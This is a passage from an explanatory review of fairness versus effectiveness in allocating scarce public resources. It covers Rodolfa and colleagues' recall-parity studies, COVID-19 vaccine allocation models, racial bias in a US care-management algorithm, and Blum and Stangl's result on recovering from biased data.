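They also described limits on matching that the strategies leave out. Undocumented immigrants cannot get permanent supportive housing, many units accept only people of a certain age or with a certain condition, and each of the county's eight areas has its own limited stock. Politicians sometimes intervene to get a particular person housed. These limits leave fewer ways to shift homes between groups, so fairness could reduce effectiveness more in practice than it did in the simulations. The predicted gains also assume that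 staff follow every recommendation, but most of the policymakers wanted people to stay involved in the decisions.

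## Four public programmes: equal reach at the same precision

The best-known evidence that fairness can be achieved with almost no loss of effectiveness comes from *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021). The study covers programmes in four settings that predict who will need help and offer it to those at highest risk. The researchers adjusted who was selected so that people in need had the same chance of getting help whichever group they belonged to. This changed the share of places that went to people in need by no more than one percentage point.

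The housing studies had to estimate how people would have done with help they never received. This study only had to check records of who later went to jail or dropped out of school. Its figures are therefore more reliable, but they measure need rather than the benefit of help.

### The four settings

Johnson County, Kansas, wanted to offer mental health care to people who were likely to return to jail. San Jose, California, has too few inspectors to visit all of its roughly 4,500 apartment buildings and other multi-unit properties each year. El Salvador's education ministry cannot afford to support every pupil who might drop out. In these three settings, the researchers worked with the governments. Each government's resources determined how many people or properties could be selected, and its priorities shaped the choice of groups.

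The researchers devised the fourth setting themselves, using public data so others could repeat the analysis. DonorsChoose is a website where US teachers raise money for classroom supplies, and about a third of the projects miss their funding target. The researchers imagined a service that could advise 1,000 struggling projects every two months.

| Setting | Predicted problem | How common it is | Places on the list | Groups compared |
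|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson County | Return to jail within a year | 12% | 500 people | White and non-white people |
| San Jose | Safety violation within a year | 43% | 500 properties | Higher- and lower-income neighbourhoods |
| El Salvador | Not returning to school next year | 25% | 10,000 pupils | Pupils much older than their classmates, and others |
| DonorsChoose | Not fully funded within four months | 24% | 1,000 projects | Schools with more and fewer poor pupils |

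### Precision among the top k

The main metric was precision among the top $k$, where $k$ is the number of places. A model gives everyone a risk score, the programme selects the $k$ people with the highest scores, and precision is the share of them who turn out to have the predicted problem. If 260 of the 500 people on the Johnson County list go back to jail, precision is 52%.

Because $k$ is fixed, maximising precision is the same as maximising the number of people in need who get a place. In three of the settings, the models were about twice as precise as a random list, and in Johnson County they were more than four times as precise.

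The fairness requirement was recall parity. The researchers chose it because these programmes offer help and cannot reach everyone, so the main danger is that they pass over people in need more often in one group than in another. They measured disparity as the ratio of one group's recall to the other's.

### Equal recall on a list of fixed length

The adjustment starts with data from a past period with known outcomes. An analyst ranks the people in each group by risk score and calculates, for each person, what the group's recall would be if the list ended with that person. The analyst then merges the groups into one list, ordered from lowest to highest by these recall figures, and takes the first $k$ people. Recall rises as a list gets longer, so apart from ties, only one division of the places gives every group the same recall.

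This shows how many places each group should have. In the next period, the programme fills each group's places with that group's highest-scoring members, so each group has its own cut-off.

Suppose 500 white and 500 non-white people will return to jail, and a programme has 500 places. A single ranking selects 300 white people, 155 of whom will return, and 200 non-white people, 105 of whom will return. Precision is 52%, but recall is 31% for white people and 21% for non-white people. If half of the people near each group's cut-off will return to jail, moving 50 places from white to non-white people removes 25 white people who will return and adds 25 non-white people who will return. Recall is then 26% in both groups, and precision is still 52%.

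Now suppose that only 30% of the non-white people just below the cut-off will return. About 63 places have to move to make recall equal, and precision falls to 49.5%. As in the earlier formula, the loss in precision depends on how many places move and how different the two sets of people are.

A division of places that equalises recall in one year may not do so in the next. Rodolfa and colleagues therefore trained their models on one period, used a second to choose a model and divide the places, and tested the result on a third. They repeated this over five to ten test periods in each setting.

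### Results

The first test used data from a single year in Johnson County and compared many models with and without the adjustment. The adjustment lowered precision by an average of 0.0006, or 0.3 people on a list of 500. The standard deviation was 0.0087, about four people, so some models almost certainly became more precise after the adjustment, which is possible because the scores are only predictions.

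The full test covered all four settings. Before the adjustment, recall in Johnson County was 50% higher for white people than for non-white people, and the disparity in El Salvador was as high as 250%. The adjustment substantially reduced the disparities and hardly changed precision. Tests of the difference in precision gave p-values of 0.84 for Johnson County, 0.47 for San Jose, 0.71 for El Salvador and 0.83 for DonorsChoose.

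A high p-value does not show that two figures are equal, so the size of the differences is more informative. No difference exceeded one percentage point, which would be five people in Johnson County or 100 pupils in El Salvador. Where precision is about 50%, a loss of one point is a price of fairness of 2%. The results are therefore compatible with a price of fairness of zero, but also with one slightly higher than in most of the refugee simulations.

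In this comparison, unlike the one for homeless youth, the fair strategy had no extra information about people. The models behind both lists could already use group membership to predict risk. The fair strategy also used it to divide the places, and if the scores are accurate, dividing places this way can only lower precision.

The researchers also compared three racial and ethnic groups in Johnson County. Without the adjustment, recall was 40% to 100% higher for white people than for Black people, depending on the period. The adjustment made recall nearly equal for the two groups. The results for Hispanic people, who made up only about 11% of the population, were similar but varied more from one period to the next.

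### Why precision changed so little

Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that the short lists are part of the reason. When a programme can help only a small share of those in need, the cut-off is high, and many people just above and just below it need help. Replacing some of the people just above the cut-off with people just below it changes how the places are divided between groups but has little effect on how many people on the list need help.

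They expect larger losses when a programme has more places or when a model predicts much less accurately for one group. With more places, the cut-off falls further down the ranking, where people in need are sparser, so more places have to move to close the same gap. When the model is less accurate for one group, recall for that group starts lower, and the programme has to select many people who do not need help in order to find enough who do.

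Later work in Johnson County fits this explanation. *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (Rodolfa, Yoder and colleagues, 2025) found that the model performed about equally well for each racial and ethnic group among people with the highest scores. Among people with lower scores, it did worse for Black people than for white or Hispanic people. The model should therefore work about equally well for each group if the list is short, but not if it is long.

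The original study also tried lists of different lengths in Johnson County. Precision was essentially the same with and without the adjustment at every length, so the result does not depend on having exactly 500 places. But this does not confirm the explanation, which implies that precision should eventually fall as lists get longer. The lists may not have been long enough for that to happen.

Another test resampled the Johnson County data so that Hispanic people made up from 5% to 38% of the population. It compared the adjustment with a more complex method, which picks the best model for each group separately and then equalises recall. When Hispanic people were less than about 20% of the population, the complex method was worse at closing the gap between them and white people. The researchers think that a model chosen for its results on a small group may have scored well by chance. If the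 model seems more precise than it is, the programme gives the group too few places.

### Other ways to reduce the disparities

On the same data, a different method can make fairness appear to reduce precision. *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani, 2021) compared several methods on the same four problems. Using separate cut-offs for each group removed most or all of the disparities with a negligible loss of precision.

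Choosing the fairest of many trained models did much worse. For DonorsChoose, removing the disparity this way meant losing nearly half of the precision. In Johnson County, the method greatly reduced precision and still left recall 27% higher in one group than in the other. In San Jose, it did not reduce the disparity at all. An analyst who tried only this method could have plotted what looked like a steep Pareto frontier, even though much better strategies were available.

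Withholding group membership from the models did not reliably reduce disparities either. It reduced them somewhat for DonorsChoose and El Salvador, made no difference in San Jose, and made the Johnson County lists slightly less fair. Changing the mix of people in the training data helped in only some settings.

Lamba and colleagues also tested a method that builds the fairness requirement into training. It reduced the disparities only slightly in three settings and increased them in El Salvador. The method is designed to equalise errors when a model sorts everyone into two classes, usually at a score of 0.5. A programme with 500 places needs a much higher cut-off, and the errors may not be equal there.

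### Later tests of the claim

Carnegie Mellon University, where the researchers worked, announced the published study with the quotation "You actually can get both." The paper more cautiously presents the four settings as counterexamples to the assumption that fairness must substantially reduce accuracy, and calls for more work on when fairness does have that effect.

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, offer some support for the role of short lists. They looked for models that nearly equalise three measures across groups: precision, the share of people in need whom the model misses, and the share of other people whom it wrongly selects. Exact equality on all three is impossible unless the groups have equal rates of need or the predictions are perfect. If small differences are acceptable, many models can qualify, and in experiments on five datasets, shortening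 the list could increase their number. But the number of qualifying models does not show how much precision a programme would lose by choosing one.

Goethals and colleagues tested this more directly by measuring the loss of precision on six datasets while varying the share of people selected from 1% to 100%. Averaged over these shares, equal recall lowered precision by 0 to 1.4 percentage points, while allocation parity lowered it by up to 6.9 points.

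The losses behind these averages differed greatly between short and long lists. In four of the six datasets, the loss was greatest when few people were selected, the opposite of what Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani expected. Goethals and colleagues only partially agree with the earlier finding. In their data, the loss on very short lists was negligible only if many more people were in need than could be selected and the model was good enough. They also found that making the data noisier for the disadvantaged group alone increased the loss, as the earlier study had predicted.

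In the three government programmes, need was much greater than capacity. San Jose's list covered about 11% of properties, while 43% had violations. El Salvador's covered about 3% of pupils in the state of San Salvador, while 25% dropped out. The gap was smallest in Johnson County, which had places for about 6% of the eligible population and a return rate of 12%.

*Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* shows that equalising recall can greatly reduce the number of people in need a programme reaches when its model predicts need much better in one group than the other. Suppose two groups have 1,000 people each, 100 people in each group need help, and there are 100 places. The model identifies everyone in need in the first group but does no better than random selection in the second. The unconstrained strategy gives all the places to the first group and reaches 100 people in need. To equalise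 recall, the programme has to give about 91 places to the second group, and it reaches only about 18 people in need overall. If each group had 10,000 people, with still only 100 in need, the programme would reach about two.

The paper's weaker variant of recall parity compares how many people in need the programme reaches in each group with how many it could reach by giving that group every place. In the first version of the example, those maximums are 100 and 10. Splitting the places equally reaches 50 and 5, half the maximum in each case, for a total of 55. With two groups, the total under this requirement is always at least half of the best possible total, provided the programme can use a different rule for each group.

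The claim of a negligible trade-off therefore holds for short lists when many more people need help than can get it and the model works about equally well for each group near the cut-off. It does not hold for scarce resources in general. The evidence from working programmes also comes mainly from one research group, which had earlier found a very modest loss of accuracy in a similar jail diversion project in Los Angeles. Goethals and colleagues ran independent tests, but on standard research datasets, such as census records and photographs of celebrities.

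### Whether the help worked

Precision measures the share of people on a list who need help, not the share who benefit from it. In the invented example with 500 places, suppose outreach keeps 20% of white people in need out of jail but only 10% of non-white people in need. The original list then prevents 41.5 returns to jail on average, while the list with equal recall prevents 39, which is 6% fewer, even though both lists have 52% precision. If outreach worked better for non-white people, the list with equal recall would prevent more returns than the original.

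Equal recall does not guarantee outcome parity either. Lamba and colleagues point out that pupils who work in the afternoon may be unable to attend extra tutoring, and that programmes offered only in English may not help people with another first language. They also warn that recorded outcomes can be biased. For example, if police arrest one group more readily than another for the same behaviour, the records exaggerate that group's risk of reoffending. A list can then have equal recall according to the records without being equally good at finding the people it is meant to help.

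Johnson County has since tested the outreach itself in a randomised trial, reported by Rodolfa, Yoder and colleagues. Between May 2019 and January 2020, the trial enrolled people at high, medium and low risk of returning to jail. The high-risk group had 276 people selected for outreach and 232 for comparison. Over the following year, 16% of the comparison group used the county's mental health services, and outreach raised this by 10.8 percentage points.

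The effects on crime and jail were less certain. Outreach reduced the share of high-risk people arrested by an estimated 6 percentage points from 24% (p = 0.10), and average time in jail by about 12 days from 44 (p = 0.08). The share who returned to jail, the outcome the model predicts, fell by an estimated 3.7 percentage points from 51%, but this could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). The pandemic reduced jail bookings and replaced home visits with letters, which made any effect harder to detect. For people at medium and low risk, the effects on arrests and jail were small and inconsistent.

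The trial did not report effects by race, so it cannot show whether shifting places between racial groups would change the total benefit. It also did not compare lists with and without equal recall. The researchers planned to introduce the adjustment while preparing the system for regular use.

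## Scarce COVID-19 vaccines: when the fairer plan also saves more

In several studies of COVID-19 vaccines, the plan that did more for disadvantaged groups also saved more lives overall. Rumpler and Lipsitch (2024), in *Equity considerations in COVID-19 vaccine allocation modelling*, looked for studies that modelled who should get the first doses and reported results for separate groups, such as races or age groups. They reviewed 251 papers and found only six that did both, then found six more by following citations. Most other modelling studies reported only totals, so readers cannot tell from them which groups gained.

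In six of the twelve studies, the most effective plan was also the best one for disadvantaged groups, or gave them priority. Rumpler and Lipsitch conclude that the expected conflict between equity and efficiency was often absent or weak. But the studies defined equity in different ways, and most compared only a short list of plans. A plan that beats another on both equity and efficiency may still not be the best available, so most of these comparisons do not measure how much effectiveness, if any, a plan must lose to be fairer.

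### Why the two aims can agree

A dose directly prevents a death only if the person who gets it would otherwise have died of the disease. Suppose that, without a vaccine, a disease will kill 2 in every 1,000 people in a disadvantaged group and 1 in every 1,000 other people. If a vaccine prevents 95% of these deaths, 10,000 doses save 19 lives in the disadvantaged group and 9.5 among everyone else. A strategy that maximises lives saved will therefore vaccinate the disadvantaged group first. In kidney allocation, by contrast, maximising the years of life gained puts older patients at a disadvantage, because they have fewer years to gain from a transplant.

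By March 2021, COVID-19 had killed Black and Hispanic people in the US at roughly twice the rate of White people, after adjusting for age. But the risk of death rises steeply with age, and most minority groups are younger. *Ethnic homophily affects vaccine prioritization strategies* (Kadelka, Islam et al., 2022) reports that 20.2% of non-Hispanic White and Asian people were over 65, compared with 9.3% of everyone else. Vaccinating strictly by age therefore favours White people, even when younger people of colour are at higher risk.

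### Neighbourhoods in California and Minnesota

Wrigley-Field, Kiang and colleagues (2021), in *Geographically targeted COVID-19 vaccination is more equitable and averts more deaths*, measured this effect using 2020 death certificates from California and Minnesota. They excluded care home residents and, where possible, health workers, because both groups had already had priority. Vaccinating everyone aged 75 or over would have covered 65% of the White people who died in each state. It would have covered only 40% of the Black people and 35% of the Latino people who died in California, and 33% and 27% in Minnesota.

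The researchers then tested rules that also considered where people lived. They grouped neighbourhoods by a deprivation index and by whether each was in a major metropolitan area. Their rule kept the statewide age threshold, but also made younger people eligible in any type of neighbourhood where their age group's death rate was higher than the state average for the youngest group already eligible. They chose an index that leaves out race because US law and politics make it difficult to allocate vaccines by race directly.

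The main measure was the death rate among everyone eligible. If doses go to eligible people at random, a higher rate means each dose prevents more deaths. Adding high-risk neighbourhoods raised the rate by 3 to 9%, depending on the state and the age threshold. The gain was small because few people lived in the added neighbourhoods.

Some states tried to help minority groups by lowering the age threshold for everyone, which worked much less well. The table compares the two approaches at a point when people aged 70 to 74 were next in line.

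| Newly eligible people | Deaths per 100,000, California | Deaths per 100,000, Minnesota |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone aged 70 to 74 | 210 | 168 |
| Everyone aged 70 to 74, and people aged 60 to 69 in high-risk neighbourhoods | 222 | 179 |
| Everyone aged 60 to 74 | 145 | 95 |

The targeted rule reached people whose death rate was higher than that of people reached under the broad rule, by 53% in California and 88% in Minnesota. Most of this advantage arose because the broad rule opened eligibility to millions of fairly low-risk people in their sixties, who then competed with older people for doses.

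The evidence that the targeted rule is fairer is weaker. Wrigley-Field and colleagues call a rule inequitable if lower-risk White people become eligible before higher-risk people of colour. A rule that ranks people strictly by risk cannot be inequitable in this sense, so fairness and effectiveness agree by definition. The racial make-up of the eligible group is a more independent test. Compared with the broad rule, the targeted rule raised the share of people of colour in that group from 8% to 11% in Minnesota, but made no meaningful difference in California.

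Another rule offered vaccines to every adult in the neighbourhoods with the most deaths. In California, applying this rule to the 500 worst-hit neighbourhoods would have prevented 8% fewer deaths than vaccinating people aged 65 to 69 statewide, if it only made younger adults eligible. If the local effort also made older residents 50% more likely to get vaccinated, it would have prevented 17% more deaths. The gain would come from reaching older people who were already eligible, which a statewide programme could also attempt.

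### Fewer doses, more lives saved

Rumpler, Feldman and colleagues (2023) found in *Fairness and efficiency considerations in COVID-19 vaccine allocation strategies* that vaccinating front-line workers, such as teachers, drivers and shop staff, before people aged 65 to 74 would give more doses to people who are not White but save fewer lives in every racial group. US federal advisers recommended vaccinating in this order, according to *Public Perspectives on COVID-19 Vaccine Prioritization*.

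| Racial or ethnic group | Share of doses (aged 65–74 / front-line) | Lives saved per million people vaccinated (aged 65–74 / front-line) |
|---|---|---|
| White | 74.6% / 58.2% | 192 / 21 |
| Hispanic | 9.0% / 19.7% | 82 / 24 |
| Black | 10.0% / 13.2% | 78 / 15 |
| Asian | 4.7% / 5.4% | 15 / 3 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 0.5% / 0.7% | 5.4 / 1.8 |
| Pacific Islander | 0.1% / 0.2% | 1.0 / 0.7 |
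| Two or more races | 0.9% / 2.6% | 1.5 / 0.6 |
| Everyone | 100% / 100% | 375 / 66 |

The figures for Hispanic people show how this happens. Out of a million doses, they would get 90,000 if the doses went to people aged 65 to 74, and 197,000 if the doses went to front-line workers. But the expected death rate is 95.2 per 100,000 among the older Hispanic people and only 12.6 among the Hispanic front-line workers, who are much younger. A vaccine that prevents 95% of deaths would therefore save about 82 Hispanic lives if given to the older group and about 24 if given to front-line workers.

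An evaluator who looked only at shares would choose the worse plan. Vaccinating front-line workers gives people of colour 42% of the doses instead of 25%, and they make up 69% of the people saved instead of 49%. But it saves only 45 people of colour per million doses, compared with 183 under the other plan. Their share of the people saved is higher mainly because vaccinating front-line workers saves so few White people. Rumpler and Lipsitch therefore advise researchers to report both doses and outcomes for each group.

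The result is less clear for years of life, because younger people have more years to lose. Vaccinating people aged 65 to 74 still saves about three times as many years in total. It also saves more years in every group except Pacific Islanders, for whom the estimate is too uncertain to tell which plan is better.

Rumpler and colleagues also count only the people whom the vaccine protects directly. Front-line workers meet more people, so vaccinating them might prevent more infections in others. The researchers cite another model in which vaccinating essential workers or younger adults earlier reduced deaths, though it assumed strict social distancing and a vaccine that strongly limits transmission. Rumpler and colleagues assume that front-line workers are 1.56 times as likely to die of COVID-19 as other people of the same age, race and state. Vaccinating the older group saves more lives in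 every racial group until that figure reaches about 2.5.

This study is consistent with the one on neighbourhoods, because both found that more people survive when doses go to those at the highest risk of death. Living in a deprived city neighbourhood at 65 is a better guide to that risk than front-line work, since many front-line workers are young. Rumpler and colleagues point out that Hispanic people aged 45 to 54 had a higher death rate in 2020 than White people aged 55 to 64. They expect that well-chosen lower age thresholds for high-risk groups would be fairer and save more lives than using age alone.

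### Equal doses for every region

Risk also differs between regions, so allocation parity between them need not produce outcome parity. *Errors in Converting Principles to Protocols*, a critique of US vaccine policy, describes how the federal government sent doses to states in proportion to their populations, even when infections were surging in only some of them. The health secretary called this policy fair.

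*Design of Targeted Community-Based Resource Allocation in the Presence of Vaccine Hesitancy* (2024) estimates how many more deaths equal allocation could cause. In its model of four regions, the plan designed to minimise deaths resulted in 43,900 deaths. Allocating resources equally raised this to 44,594, or 1.6% more. Deaths fell slightly in three regions, by 262 in total, but rose by 956 in the fourth. A looser equity requirement raised the overall total by only 0.7%.

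### Testing every plan

Kadelka and colleagues divided the US population into ten groups by age, ethnicity and how much contact people's jobs involve, and simulated the spread of COVID-19 through 2021. Each plan assigned every group to a phase of the vaccine programme. Plans could have one to five phases, or ten phases. The researchers tested all of the roughly 2.9 million that could be optimal, so a poor search cannot explain their results.

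The study used only two ethnic categories. One combined non-Hispanic White and Asian people, and the other, which the study calls people of colour, contained everyone else. In the scenario the researchers consider most likely, people mix mainly within their own category, and people of colour are three times as likely to have high-contact jobs. With four phases, the best plan that ignored ethnicity led to 11,610 more deaths than the best plan that used it, an increase of about 1.4%.

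With ten phases, the best plan that used ethnicity put older people of colour ahead of White and Asian people of the same age, but put White and Asian people first among younger people with the same type of job. Younger White and Asian people have more contact with older people, so vaccinating them protects more people at high risk.

As in the study of homeless youth, the gain comes from a wider policy class. In *Evaluation of the United States COVID-19 vaccine allocation strategy*, Islam, Oraby and colleagues (2021) used an earlier version of the model that did not include ethnicity. They found that no plan they tested could reduce deaths by more than 0.19% compared with the official US strategy. So a strategy can be very close to the Pareto frontier for one policy class but further from the frontier for a wider one.

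Even so, some conflict remained. The plan that minimised total deaths resulted in 801,600, including 292,400 among people of colour. The plan that minimised deaths among people of colour lowered that figure to 267,500 but raised the total by 8.8%, to 872,300. Compared with the first plan, it led to about 25,000 fewer deaths among people of colour and about 96,000 more among everyone else.

Few people would call that plan fair, so 8.8% is not a realistic estimate of the effectiveness lost to fairness. Requiring equal death rates would change much less, because the plan with the fewest deaths already had similar rates, roughly 0.26% for people of colour and 0.24% for White and Asian people. But people of colour are younger on average, so similar overall rates mean they still faced a higher risk at any given age. Kadelka and colleagues did not test the stricter requirement of equal risk at each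 age.

The two aims can also diverge when the main metric is not lives saved. *Learning Fair Policies for Infectious Diseases Mitigation using Path Integral Control* (Jia, Park and colleagues, 2025) modelled vaccination and lockdowns in high-, middle- and low-income regions. Its main metric was the cost of lost work and control measures, and a lost worker in the high-income region counted three times as much as one in the low-income region. With no fairness requirement, the best strategy prioritised the high-income region for vaccination, even though the low-income region had a higher death rate.

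Adding a small weight on fairness reduced the gap between regions by 20% at almost no extra cost, while larger weights clearly raised the cost. This fits the general pattern that the first few changes to an optimal plan add the least cost.

### A greedy search in Johnson County, Iowa

One study seems to show a fair strategy beating an unconstrained one with the same metric and information. Keithley, Bonner and Pemmaraju (2025), in *Models and Algorithms for Balancing Efficiency and Equity in Vaccine Allocation*, simulated an outbreak in Johnson County, Iowa (not the Kansas county in the previous section). Their model contained 145,984 simulated people, linked by shared homes, schools and workplaces. Infections spread along these links at random.

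The health department had to divide a limited number of vaccine shipments among 72 small areas before the outbreak spread widely. Within each area, doses went to residents at random. The researchers assumed that everyone offered a dose would accept it and that the vaccine would work perfectly.

The simulation was run with three protected groups. The first was the 15,898 people in neighbourhoods with high social vulnerability, who were more likely in the model to catch the disease. The second was the 23,141 people with poor access to hospitals, who were more likely to become severely ill. The third was the 34,579 essential workers, who had extra contacts at work.

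The algorithm looked for the plan with the highest value of

$$\text{share of infections averted} - \alpha \times \text{disparity}.$$

Disparity is the infection rate in the protected group divided by the rate among everyone else. If the protected group's rate is lower, disparity counts as 1, so favouring the group further does not improve measured fairness. The score is a weighted sum, with $\alpha$ as the weight on fairness. The unconstrained strategy sets $\alpha$ to zero.

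There are too many possible plans to test them all, so the researchers used a greedy algorithm, which places one shipment at a time. For each area, it simulates the outbreak with the next shipment sent there. It then sends the shipment to the area where it would improve the score the most, and repeats this until the vaccines run out. It never moves a shipment it has already placed.

Making the allocation fairer to people in vulnerable neighbourhoods raised total infections by at most 3%, whatever the number of vaccines. When there were enough vaccines for 5% of the population, every strategy that gave weight to fairness brought disparity down to 1, compared with 1.4 for the unconstrained strategy. The unconstrained strategy reached a disparity of 1 only when there were enough vaccines for about 15% of the population.

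The results for people with poor hospital access were similar. Severe infections rose by at most 1% with the largest weight on fairness (0.5).

For essential workers, the strategy with the largest weight had the lowest disparity and the fewest infections. It also reached equal infection rates with about 10% fewer vaccines than the unconstrained strategy.

This can happen because a greedy search does not always find the unconstrained optimum. It can miss a good plan if the first shipment to an area does little and the second does a lot, which may be the case when an outbreak stops only after enough people are immune.

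Suppose there are two vaccine shipments. In a district with many essential workers, the first shipment would avert 4 infections and a second would avert 16 more. In a suburb, each shipment would avert 6. The greedy search sends the first shipment to the suburb because 6 is more than 4, then sends the second there for the same reason. This averts 12 infections, while sending both to the workers' district would avert 20.

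Now suppose a fairness weight makes protecting the workers' district worth 3 extra infections averted. The first shipment goes there, because its value of 7 now exceeds the alternative's 6, and so does the second. The fair strategy averts 20 infections. This plan was always available, and the fairness weight leads the search to it.

Keithley and colleagues do not say whether this is what happened with the essential workers. It is plausible, because the workers had many contacts and vaccinating them could have protected many other people. They note that their score lacks diminishing returns, a property that often guarantees that a greedy search will come reasonably close to the best plan. The share of infections averted lacks it too, so the unconstrained search had no such guarantee either. Chance may also have contributed, since the outbreaks were random.

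The other algorithms in the study also suggest that the search method affects the results. With the same weight on fairness and enough vaccines for 20% of the population, the greedy search led to about 7% fewer infections than simulated annealing, a method that makes random changes to a plan and usually keeps the improvements. With enough vaccines for 30%, a different greedy method with a slightly different objective led to about 5% fewer infections than the original greedy search, though with somewhat more disparity. These differences are larger than the 3% increase in infections attributed to fairness, so the true increase could be higher or lower.

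When essential workers and people over 65 were five times as likely as others in their area to get a dose, the fairness weight barely changed infections or disparity. This local rule already protected the workers, so dividing shipments differently between areas could correct little more.

### When the disease model ignores vulnerability

A weight on fairness can reduce a disparity only if the model predicts it. To test this, Keithley and colleagues planned vaccinations with a disease model that left out the extra risks vulnerable people face. They then evaluated the plans in the full model, with those risks included.

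Total infections were similar to those in the original experiment, but people in vulnerable neighbourhoods caught the disease up to about three times as often as everyone else. The disparity grew as more vaccines became available. Making the algorithm put more weight on fairness hardly helped, because the simpler model predicted little benefit from sending more doses to these neighbourhoods.

A health department that checked only the overall infection rate would have seen almost nothing wrong. Vulnerable people made up about 11% of the population, so even a large change in their infection rate could have only a limited effect on the overall rate. The department would also have missed the problem if it had checked for disparities with the simpler model, because that model contained the same error as the plan.

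The threefold figure applies to a simulation in which the researchers chose how strongly vulnerability affects infection. They designed this effect to change who gets infected but not how many people do, which helps explain why the totals stayed so close. In a real outbreak, leaving out the extra risks could also make the predicted total wrong.

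## Extra care for chronically ill patients: when the main metric is the wrong one

An algorithm can predict accurately and still send help to the wrong people if it predicts the wrong outcome. A widely used US algorithm chose patients for extra care by predicting how much their treatment would cost. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, so the algorithm passed over many Black patients who were sicker than the White patients it selected. When researchers built a similar algorithm that predicted illness instead, it selected nearly twice as many Black patients, and the patients it selected had more illness overall.

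### An accurate prediction of the wrong thing

Many US health systems run care management programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Because these programmes are expensive, health systems use algorithms to choose who gets in. By industry estimates, such tools assess about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the largest of these tools. Commercial algorithms are usually secret, but the researchers could see this one's inputs, the outcome it was trained to predict, its scores and what later happened to the patients.

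The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm gave each patient a risk score based on the previous year's insurance claims, without using race. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th for the programme.

The score predicted a patient's total medical costs in the coming year. Black and White patients with the same score had similar actual costs. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But Black patients were sicker at the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

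The two findings are compatible because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a White patient to get the same score. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers to care, such as transport, work and childcare, and to discrimination and distrust of doctors.

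A simple check for allocation parity would have wrongly suggested that the algorithm favoured Black patients, who made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile. Requiring equal selection rates would have reduced their share, even though they averaged 1.9 active chronic conditions, compared with 1.2 for White patients.

### Replacing cost with health

To show how large the bias was, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The change in a real programme would probably be smaller, because the simulation used patients' actual health, which an algorithm has to predict, and never replaced a White patient with a sicker White patient.

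A second experiment is a better guide to what a programme could achieve. The researchers trained three new algorithms in the same way, again without using race as an input. One predicted total costs, another predicted avoidable costs (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores under each algorithm, among patients whose records were not used in training.

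| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of those selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The algorithm that predicts illness selects patients who account for 27% less spending than those selected by the algorithm that predicts costs. An analyst who judged the algorithms by total costs could easily report this as a 27% price of fairness. But the algorithm that predicts illness does 41% better when judged by illness. Neither algorithm has a fairness requirement, and each is an unconstrained strategy for its own metric. The apparent trade-off comes from using cost as a proxy for the real goal, and it disappears when the analyst measures illness directly.

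Choosing cost made some sense because the programme aimed partly to save money. A Society of Actuaries review of ten widely used algorithms also judged them by how well they predicted cost. But evidence suggests that these programmes mainly prevent medical crises and do not reduce overall spending. If so, avoidable costs would be a better financial target. By that measure, the algorithm that predicts illness does about as well as the one that predicts total costs (18.2% versus 18.7%).

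Doctors' judgement did little to correct the bias. The patients who enrolled were 19.2% Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked at random among people with similar scores. That difference could easily be due to chance. Enrolling the same number of patients with the worst predicted health would have raised the Black share to 29.2%. That group would have had 7.6% of all active chronic conditions, compared with 3.3% for the patients who enrolled.

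After the study, the manufacturer repeated the analysis on almost 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the bias. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a target that combined cost and health, which cut the excess to 7,758, an 84% reduction. (Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* gives 86%.) They planned to work together on better measures of health for a later version of the algorithm.

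### When a fairness constraint corrects biased records

The researchers reduced the bias by changing the target, without a fairness constraint. When better data are not available, a fairness constraint can sometimes reduce the bias instead. In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) prove that an algorithm trained on biased records can still find the most accurate rule if the rule must have equal recall across groups in those records.

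Their proof covers two kinds of bias against a disadvantaged group, separately or together. The records may leave out some of its members, at different rates for those who need help and those who do not. The records may also mark some members who need help as not needing it. Both kinds of error must be random among people with the same true need. The proof also assumes that the best rule selects the same share of each group and is equally accurate in both, which implies that the groups have equal rates of need.

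For example, suppose group A has 600 people and group B has 200. The best rule selects half of each group. Of the people it selects, 80% need help, compared with 20% of the others. Now suppose the records miss half of the need in B. Of the 100 people in B whom the best rule would select, 80 need help but only 40 appear to. An algorithm that minimises errors as measured against the records will select nobody in B, because selecting these 100 people would produce 60 apparent errors and leaving them out produces 40.

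Recall parity prevents this. If the algorithm selects nobody in B, recall there is zero, so parity requires it to select nobody in A either. That would add 180 errors in A to avoid 20 apparent errors in B, so the algorithm keeps the best rule for both groups. The true number of errors in B is then 40 instead of 100. The best rule satisfies recall parity even in the biased records, because random mislabelling removes the same share of people in need from those the rule selects as from those it doesn't.

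Let $r$ be group B's share of the population, $\eta$ the error rate of the best rule, and $\nu$ the share of people in need in B whom the records mislabel. With mislabelling alone, the constraint recovers the best rule if

$$(1-r)(1-2\eta) + r\big[(1-\eta)(1-2\nu) - \eta\big] > 0.$$

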